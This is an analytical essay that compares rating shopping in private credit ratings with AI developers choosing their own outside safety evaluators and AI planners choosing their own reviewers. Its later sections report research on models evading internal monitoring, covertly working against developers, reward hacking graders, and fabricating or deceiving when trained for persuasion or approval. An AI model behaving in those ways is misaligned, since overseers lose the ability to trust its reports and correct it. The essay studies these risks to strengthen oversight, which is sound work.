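The NAIC has a small office that assesses securities itself, which provides a rough check on private ratings. The results appear in *Financial Times* articles that the European agency Scope Ratings (2026) submitted to ESMA. In 2023, private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than the office's own assessments. The gap was 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. Of 109 securities that moved from an assessment by the office to a private rating that year, 80 percent were rated higher and 4 percent lower.

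The second figure is weaker evidence that agencies bent their standards than it appears to be. An insurer that thinks the office's grade is fair has no reason to pay for another, so most of the securities that moved would have gone up even if every agency was honest. That would be rating shopping, which still leaves insurers with too little capital but doesn't require any agency to bend its standards. The office's grades could also be too strict.

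In May 2025 Fitch cited the comparison in a report critical of smaller agencies. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), one of the largest of them, called the comparison "statistically unsound". The NAIC had already taken the study off its website for "further editorial work". No new version had appeared as of October 2025, though journalists found a copy of the original on Egan-Jones's website.

In the same month, the Bank for International Settlements, which advises the world's central banks, warned that ratings on insurers' private loans might be systematically inflated. It said smaller agencies might face commercial pressure to give favorable ratings. That incentive was plausible, but the strongest statistical evidence came the following year.

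### What the agencies say in reply

*Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, compared private and public ratings using insurers' accounts instead of defaults. Privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated assets with the same grade, although yearly loss rates were below 1 percent, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. KBRA executives Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) published a detailed response.

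Critics of the Columbia study say that it counts write-downs in insurers' books, which can happen without a default, and treats a loss of one dollar like a loss of millions. The Chicago study, by Drexler and Polacek, partly answers this objection because it finds a gap in defaults as well. Critics also say that the strongest Columbia results concern junk-rated debt, which makes up only about a tenth of privately rated holdings. This objection is harder to dismiss because the Chicago study found the gap among safer bonds and none among junk. Both studies find that private ratings understate risk, but they disagree about which bonds are affected.

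KBRA's best argument may be that the Columbia data do not identify which agency issued each rating, and the main Chicago comparison groups all private ratings together. A few lenient agencies could therefore account for the whole gap, and neither result shows that KBRA's own ratings are inflated.

KBRA (2026) says in *Unpublished Ratings* that it uses the same methods and controls for private and public ratings. In a separate comparison, KBRA (2026) finds the two kinds almost equally stable, scoring 96.1 and 96 percent on its own index. Stability does not establish accuracy, because an agency that never downgrades anything has perfectly stable ratings. According to the KBRA executives' own summary of the Columbia study, private ratings had fewer downgrades and more losses.

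The two sides also disagree about how much money is at stake. The Columbia study estimates that accurate ratings would raise insurers' required capital by about $4 billion, which Cox and colleagues call insignificant beside the industry's total capital of $753 billion. Absolute Strategy Research, cited in the *Financial Times* articles, estimates $30 billion to $35 billion. These figures may be compatible, because life insurers hold about 8.7 times the required capital and would need about $35 billion more to keep that ratio after a $4 billion increase in the requirement.

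Either sum is manageable for the industry as a whole, but exposure varies among insurers. Private ratings cover 6.7 percent of New York Life's bond portfolio and about a quarter of the $100 billion portfolio at Global Atlantic, which the private equity firm KKR owns. An industry average is a poor measure of whether the insurers that rely most on private ratings have enough capital.

An insurer could also prefer smaller agencies for reasons other than leniency. They are faster, often specialize in small or unusual borrowers, and may charge less than half of what the big three do for an initial analysis of a company. But these advantages would not explain a higher default rate at the same grade.

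### Egan-Jones under scrutiny

Egan-Jones once had a reason to contradict S&P because it served subscribers, but it now does much of its business in private ratings, which it began issuing in 2014. It issued more than 3,200 ratings on private deals in 2025 with about 25 analysts, according to the Swedish business report *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026). That is about 128 ratings per analyst, or roughly one every two working days.

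Egan-Jones replies that its analysts have more than 13 days on average for new deals, excluding simpler work such as updates. Both figures can be right if many of the ratings are updates or if analysts work on several deals at once. The company also says that its private ratings have had far fewer defaults than expected, and that its ratings of 1,170 issuers were within 0.19 notches of another major agency's on average. That last comparison covers public ratings, but critics are worried about the private ones.

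Apollo's chief executive said that its insurer, Athene, does not use Egan-Jones, and BlackRock and Blue Owl exclude Egan-Jones ratings in some of their fund documents. An analyst at another agency told the *Financial Times* that the agency had received lists of businesses rated BB by Egan-Jones or HR Ratings, and would typically have rated such businesses between CCC+ and B-, several notches lower. The analyst was anonymous and worked for a competitor, so this evidence is only suggestive.

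In January 2026, Bermuda's financial regulator removed Egan-Jones from its list of recognized rating agencies. In March, while considering the firm's application to rate asset-backed and government securities, the SEC issued an order questioning whether it had the financial and managerial resources to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". In 2013, the SEC had barred the firm from rating these securities for 18 months over misstatements about its experience. The March order did not affect its existing licenses. Egan-Jones answered that its ratings are paid for mostly by investors, "thereby assuring independence". That argument is weak when the investor is an insurer that can hold less capital when the rating is high.

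Egan-Jones also pointed to failures elsewhere. The car lender Tricolor collapsed in 2025 amid allegations of fraud, months after KBRA had rated the top tranche of one of the lender's deals AAA. Fraud can mislead an honest agency, so the case is poor evidence of ratings inflation, but it increased regulators' interest in the market.

### Regulators start to check the ratings

Since 2022 the NAIC has required insurers to submit the rating agency's written reasons for each private rating. Since 2024 an insurer that fails to do so has had to treat the bond as if it were rated CCC, which requires capital equal to 23.8 percent of the bond's value.

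An amendment passed in August 2024 goes further and lets the NAIC's office challenge a rating it considers unreasonable. The office can compare the rating with those of similar securities, consider the bond's interest rate, or do its own analysis. The interest rate is a promising check because in the Chicago study it predicted defaults where the private rating did not. Drexler and Polacek say the power takes effect in January 2026, but KBRA says the start has been delayed. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* that in September 2026 the NAIC was also planning new checks on ratings and valuations across $1.2 trillion of insurers' private credit, a broader category than privately rated debt.

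European regulators are considering how far to rely on private ratings. The EU's rules on rating agencies exclude private ratings, and in 2026 ESMA asked for evidence on whether that should continue. William Cox, KBRA's chief rating officer, said the firm would welcome full regulation of its private ratings. In Britain, an insurer may consult a private rating but must still make its own assessment, which has to meet the regulator's standards. This reduces the benefit of choosing a lenient agency, but an insurer that grades its own investments also has a conflict of interest, and the regulator has to check its assessments.

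## AI developers that choose their own outside evaluators

Companies that build advanced AI models now promise outside safety evaluations, and so far each company chooses its own evaluators. The evaluators check such things as whether a model could help with a cyberattack, whether it deceives the people who train it, and whether its developer would notice. Most of the people who would be harmed by a wrong evaluation have no say in choosing the evaluator, much like the buyers of rated bonds.

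### A promise to hire an auditor

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company promised to set up internal controls, bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and have a committee of its own board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text allows that the steps might later become law.

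The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September it was to judge whether a company's controls worked, but in the December statement it is "to monitor model safety", which could mean watching the models themselves.

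Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a firm that had helped design the controls, or by agreeing on a scope too narrow to reveal serious problems. The accord also leaves open whether the public will see any of the reports.

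Desai has an interest in the matter because she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from rules that favor accredited firms. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also has an interest. In his Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), he asks for rules partly so that careless auditors cannot undercut careful ones. Cut-price auditors in Gujarat often invented their readings, which supports his point.

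### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given one outside group wider access than OpenAI has given anyone. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and what risks they pose. The six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

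METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up the right to veto them, but it can make METR remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it does not reveal the removed material. Before 2008, by contrast, an investor usually had no way to learn that an agency had privately shown a bank a low rating.

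Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish. In its announcement, Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The paper came out a month before the October terms, which do not change this.

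Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with ties like these might have to withdraw. The laboratory studies of conflicts of interest suggest that loyalty can sway people's judgment without their noticing, though nobody has shown that this has happened at METR.

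In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight. METR now has far deeper access, but the accord's promise of an "auditor" still suggests a profession with agreed standards, which AI evaluation does not yet have.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get employee-like access there too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

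The table compares the main terms with those at Anthropic. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; redaction in categories fixed beforehand |
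| METR at OpenAI (first phase) | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, data and records, for four months | Redaction; restrictions on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Redaction; nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
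| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

OpenAI chose all four organizations, and it must also approve the individual Transluce staff who take part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but a company that approves individual evaluators could also exclude those it expects to be harshest.

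OpenAI sets the limits of each study and leaves the evaluators some freedom within them. METR decides what to look for, but only within the training run it has agreed on with OpenAI. Transluce can ask for more access during its study, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, whereas a bank that withheld loan data from a rating agency faced no such publicity.

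Apollo Research will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Specific claims are useful because evidence can refute them. But a danger outside all four may get no attention, and readers might mistake a good result for a general endorsement.

According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Transluce's complete report will not be public. It will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some power over the company and also hears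 disputes about access and redactions.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delay is good practice for a security flaw, since early publication would help attackers. It also resembles a shadow rating, because the company learns the result before the public does and can change the product in the meantime. The change may be a real improvement, as it was when a bank added protection to a mortgage deal. Readers would need to know what the evaluator found both before and after the fix.

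Critics have focused on what the assessors can learn from staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

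Without the legal power to obtain internal records, investigators would not have learned that S&P had delayed a new rating model after a bank complained. An assessor who sees only technical records might find that OpenAI had weakened a test, but would have more trouble finding out why.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety employees that autumn, so he may have a grievance, but Transluce's description of its own access supports his criticism.

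### Evaluators that the developer chooses but does not pay

None of the studies of bond ratings could observe a company that chose its evaluator without also paying for the work. METR and Transluce come close to being chosen without being paid. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace.

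This removes the most direct conflict in the ratings market, where the agency earned its fee only if the bank liked the rating, but the evaluator still depends on the client. An evaluator of AI models needs access that only the developer can grant, and the developer can withhold it next time. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce therefore has a future project at stake while it writes its first report.

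If an evaluator charges nothing, the value of continued access replaces the fee in Bolton and colleagues' catering model. If only one in 20 softened reports ever came to light, the evaluator's reputation would have to be worth more than 20 times the access for self-interest alone to keep it honest.

METR has a valuable reputation to protect. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and donors would presumably give less to an evaluator they knew was lenient with the companies it evaluates. But donors may give partly because METR has access to those companies, so losing access could also reduce its funding. Donors can create a bias too, since an evaluator might feel some pressure to find danger if many of its donors worry about AI.

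Mowshowitz says Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience for the results. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, a possible buyer has more influence over a company than an ordinary customer does, which makes Goodfire the weakest of the four as an outside check, however useful its work may be to OpenAI.

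### Choosing among private scores

AI developers have already been able to do something close to rating shopping. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard later renamed LMArena, users compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Each model's score is calculated from millions of these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions privately in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

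This can raise the published score even if no voter is biased. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. One pair is weak evidence, but if 17 points were a typical gap, each score would have a random error of about 15 points. The best of 27 equally good versions would then score about 30 points too high on average.

The 27 versions were probably not equally good, so a developer that tests them all and releases the best has also improved its product. LMArena made this argument in its reply, and added that every developer could submit models for testing and that new votes after a model's release correct a lucky early score. The last point is a good answer if the developer releases the version it tested and voting continues. It is a weaker answer for a developer that got fewer private tests, or for a customer who chose a model during its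 first weeks.

The version of Llama 4 that was tested also differed from the one Meta released. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard for an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. A bank would cause the same confusion if it altered a bond after the bond was rated.

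### The developer that paid for the test

The dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, concerned the questions rather than how answers were marked. Epoch AI, a research group, introduced the benchmark in November 2024 and kept most of the problems private so that models could not learn the answers. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, when the best earlier models had solved about 2 percent. Epoch did not disclose until that day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

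Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and conceded that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back 50 problems to check this.

The danger was that the developer might prepare for questions it had already seen, as banks did when they used the rating agencies' own software to design CDOs. Lenient grading was not a danger, because a computer can check the answers. The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it. This does not prove that OpenAI had cheated, since the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI may have let its version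 work for longer. But a verbal promise was poor protection for a result that attracted so much attention, and readers of the original paper could not have known to ask about it.

### A critical review that Anthropic could have blocked

METR has also published criticism of companies that gave it access. In August 2026, Anthropic released a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. One section covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"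 and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

Under its contract with METR for this review, whose terms predate the October arrangement, Anthropic could have removed any part of the text, including this finding, or vetoed all of it. It did neither. METR made small changes to the wording and methods after Anthropic commented, but changed none of its conclusions.

Several other things may have protected the review. METR did not depend on Anthropic for its income. Anthropic had publicly called for stronger outside assessment a few weeks earlier, so a veto would have been embarrassing if it had become known. METR also agreed with Anthropic on the main question, which made its criticism easier to accept. Nobody yet knows what a developer would do if a review found its models too dangerous to use and billions of dollars depended on their release.

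The public still did not see all the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not check the unpublished examples, but they did learn that these were less favorable, which is more than buyers of mortgage securities usually learned.

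The review also relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so METR could miss anything that Anthropic had overlooked or left out. Rating agencies had a similar weakness when they modeled a CDO from the ratings of its bonds without looking at the loans. METR got extensive additional data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI might speed up AI research too far. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted information.

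OpenAI's treatment of METR is better evidence that evaluators do not always lose access after criticizing a developer. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* described several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. Less than a month later, OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors, and according to Mowshowitz, it has provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring again. Apollo Research has a similar history. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint work with an unflattering result for OpenAI's training: as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favor what a grader rewards over users' instructions.

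These cases are evidence against the idea that developers want only flattering evaluators, but they come from a period of unusual public attention. Сизов counted reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions every week or two from late August 2026. A developer that dropped a well-known critic would have drawn notice. Rating agencies were also known for being strict for decades before they lowered their standards.

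### How close the market is to credit ratings

Evaluators of advanced AI have even fewer possible clients than the rating agencies had. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Losing one of them would shut METR out of a large part of its field. But there are also few leading evaluators, so a developer that refuses to deal with METR cannot easily find another group with the same standing. This gives METR some leverage, which would shrink if the accord let any audit firm take its place.

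Like CDOs, AI models are hard to judge, and in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, issuers gain most from shopping for ratings when honest evaluators disagree widely. An AI developer can increase the disagreement by giving evaluators different access. It also controls what they see, whereas a rating agency could judge a company's ordinary bonds from its published accounts.

The evidence that AI evaluators face the worst incentives of the ratings market is weaker. METR and Transluce are not paid for favorable verdicts, though the accord would allow a company to hire a commercial auditor that hopes for repeat business. Evaluators also publish long reports with stated limits instead of a single grade, which makes it harder for a small concession to turn a failure into a pass. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) of a different problem, that the work may achieve little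 if the findings carry little weight in developers' decisions. In that case, evaluators would also face little pressure to soften their findings.

No rules yet make a good AI audit report valuable whether or not it is accurate, as rules did for AAA ratings. The accord calls for companies to hire an auditor but not to get a good report, though bills before Congress could make the result matter more. Customers may create demand for good reports sooner. Desai writes that outside assessments already shape which AI products businesses buy. A vendor that needs a clean report to win a contract would have much the same reason to look for a lenient auditor as a bank that needed a AAA rating.

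Inflated safety evaluations are also harder to expose than inflated credit ratings. Economists could compare two agencies' assumptions about the same CDO, and later defaults showed which ratings had been too high. OpenAI has given its four assessors mostly different questions, and a model that an evaluator wrongly calls safe may cause no visible harm for a long time. Smaller incidents will quickly show whether some evaluations were right. For the most serious risks, the best available check would be to have a second team, chosen by someone other than the developer, examine the same model and records without seeing the first team's conclusions.

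## AI planning systems that choose who summarizes or criticizes their plans

Suppose a hospital group asks an AI planning system how to move its patient records to new software. The system produces a 400-page plan for a two-year project, covering the order in which wards will switch, how staff will train and what happens if the new software fails. The group's board won't read the whole plan, so it will decide from a two-page summary and a critique, both written by AI models.

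The board is in much the same position as an investor who relied on a rating because a bond was backed by too many loans to check. Three parties could choose the models that write the summary and the critique. The developer of the planning system could build in a reviewer, and would then decide how to train it and which version to keep. The planning system could choose reviewers while it works, since many AI agents can now start other agents and give them tasks. Or the board could choose the reviewer.

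The choice can cause bias even if nobody pays the reviewer. The developer sells more if hospitals approve its plans. A planning system that earned rewards in training for getting plans approved may pick reviews that make approval more likely. The board wants a sound plan but may also like a reviewer that agrees with it. Researchers have tested single steps, such as picking the best-scoring output or judging a related model's work, rather than a whole project like this one, so the amount of bias that would result is still largely a matter of inference.

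### Sending the most favorable of ten summaries

Suppose a plan deserves 60 points out of 100, and the planning system drafts ten summaries. Every draft is honest, but some give more space to the savings and others to the fact that nobody has tested the fallback. The scores a reader would give the plan based on each draft average 60, with a standard deviation of 8. If the system sends the most favorable draft, the expected score is 72 by the best-of-several formula used earlier for bonds, or 12 points too high. Drafts from one model will resemble each other, and at a correlation of 0.75 the bias falls to 6 points. The system could also ask ten critics for an opinion and forward the mildest.

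This works only if the system can predict which draft the board will like, and AI models can be poor at such fine distinctions. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the top-scored answer captured only 21 percent of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. If the planning system were no better at predicting the board's reaction, its chosen summary would be about 3 points too favorable instead of 12.

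That protection could disappear as models or methods improve. GPT-5 captured 61 percent of the possible improvement when it compared two answers directly, but only 21 percent when it scored each answer in the same pairs separately. But *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested AI judges on research tasks with known failures, found them less reliable at picking the one sound piece of work out of several than at comparing a pair.

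The clearest experimental evidence of shopping bias comes from systems that improve themselves. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had AI models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite only if it scored better on a small test. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang preregistered the study's design, and some of their other predictions failed. A larger test led to better final instructions on one task but not on math problems, and stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did no better than keeping whatever scored highest.

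So selection inflated the reported score, but correcting for the noise did not reliably produce better work. Hu and Tang could remove the average bias in the reported improvement by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The hospital's equivalent would be a score from a reviewer that did not help choose the summary.

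Choosing the highest-scoring output from many candidates can also make the chosen output worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as the number of candidates grows. In some of the paper's experiments, true quality rose at first and then fell, because the highest scores increasingly went to outputs that the scoring model had overrated. If the planning system drafted hundreds of summaries, the highest-scoring one could exploit a weakness in the scoring model and give the board less information than an average draft would.

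A planning system that chooses its own critic can get a lenient review without relying on chance. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had 12 AI agents score each other's answers and found that some scored more generously than others. Agents whose own answers ranked higher tended to give lower scores, although this does not show that the stricter agents were more accurate. A planning system that always chooses the most generous critic is like a bank that keeps returning to the most lenient rating agency, and running the same critic again would not reveal its leniency.

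### Rewarding a reviewer for approval

A reviewer model has no income to protect, but its training could have the same effect as a fee. Suppose that during reinforcement learning, the reviewer gets one point each time a board approves a plan after reading its critique. It gets nothing for a critique that exposes the untested fallback and leads the board to reject the plan. Over thousands of plans, training would make such critiques rarer, even if nobody at the company intended it. The hospital project takes two years, so the reviewer would be rewarded for the approval long before anyone knew whether the plan had worked.

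A developer could produce the same bias without any training by choosing between versions of the critic. If boards approve 70 percent of plans after reading one version's critiques and 85 percent after reading another's, the second will probably bring fewer complaints. The developer can't tell from the approval rate alone whether the second version is better because it raises fewer false alarms or worse because it misses real flaws.

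These two examples are inferences. The closest experiments trained models to persuade people, not to criticize plans. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that bad behavior, including fabrication, increased substantially when models were rewarded only for how far they shifted beliefs. Some of the fabrication came from ordinary AI error and some from deception. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also found that models became more deceptive when they competed for the approval of simulated audiences. Using large experiments with human participants, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, although 81 percent of all their claims were accurate.

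A better reward can prevent some of this. In the 2026 persuasion study, models behaved better and were more persuasive when the researchers gave them explicit guidance on strategy, started from a stronger model and based the reward partly on how the models persuaded. A reviewer trained on approval alone is therefore a worst case, which a developer could avoid by also rewarding the reviewer for finding real flaws.

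The planning system can also learn to satisfy the reviewer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer grade-school math problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the ones it accepted. Zhou kept the model from reasoning at length, so only about 20 percent of its answers were right. The model learned to make its wrong answers more convincing. Training raised the share it accepted from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that was right stayed at about 20 percent.

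Judges from other companies also accepted many of those wrong answers. A panel of three models from different families passed 55 percent of them, even though all three had to accept an answer for it to pass. Banks could exploit the rating agencies' software in the same way when they designed CDOs. Selection had a similar effect without any training. When Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each task and kept the one its judge rated highest, the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true success rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the true success rate barely changed.

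The effect was much smaller when the model was good at the task. With normal reasoning, it answered most of the math problems correctly, and the gap was about 9 to 13 points. When Zhou repeated the training with a model from another family, the problem appeared in only three of the five runs. Today's best models would solve these math problems easily, but a two-year hospital project may be close to the limit of what a planning system can do, and Zhou's results suggest the danger is greatest near that limit.

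Zhou also found a remedy for problems with a definite answer, which is to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the given one. The judge then accepted about 1 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 percent when it was only told to recompute the answer. A reviewer of the hospital plan could similarly list the main risks of such a project before reading the summary. Nobody has shown that this works for long plans, which have no single right answer to compare against.

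### When the board chooses the reviewer

Letting the board choose removes the developer's sales motive, but people do not always prefer the most accurate adviser. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one AI model different instructions and randomly assigned about 400 people to use one of the resulting versions. Half discussed policy questions with their version, and the rest got feedback on emails they had written. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the model without special instructions and 9 percent for a version told to flatter.

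People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary model. A board that kept its highest-rated reviewer might therefore drop the one most likely to stand by a criticism. But the flattering versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary model, and Naveed and Fain found no clear difference in the quality of the finished emails. The participants also didn't risk a failed project. A hospital board has a stronger reason to want the truth than an insurer buying a private rating does.

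### Reviewers from the same family as the planner

A planning system may ask another copy of itself for a critique, or its developer may supply a related model. Research on whether AI judges favor their own work, a bias called self-preference, has produced conflicting results. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models recognized and preferred their own news summaries. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues reran that experiment and three others with an additional control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026).

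They looked at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two, then replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. If the judge voted for the replacement just as often, its mistake was not favoritism, because neither answer was its own. Across 37,448 comparisons, mistakes of this kind accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. The table gives some of the results. A negative number means the judge was less likely to vote for its own poor answer than for another model's.

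| Judge and task | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's equally poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | −18 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math problems | 33% | −5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 39% | +7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions | 65% | +23 points |

The 2024 result on summaries therefore did not hold up, but some larger models still favored their own answers. Most of the apparent bias came from judges that were unsure about hard questions. If the hospital's reviewer misses the flaw in the fallback because such flaws are hard to see, a reviewer from another company might miss it too. The mortgage ratings were so difficult to interpret for the same reason, since a bad rating could reflect either a conflict of interest or an honest error.

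Newer models still prefer their own answers in some settings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from four families answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about half as large, 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged conversations with simulated patients.

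Uncertainty alone cannot easily explain this, because random errors would push a model's rankings toward the middle. Claude Opus 5's answers ranked first overall, and the model still ranked them almost a full place higher than the other judges did. But the doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so Ansari and colleagues could not say whether each model overrated its own work or the others underrated it. The models might have different standards for a good medical answer.

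Style may account for much of models' preference for their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then judge the selections. They found no overall self-preference after accounting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

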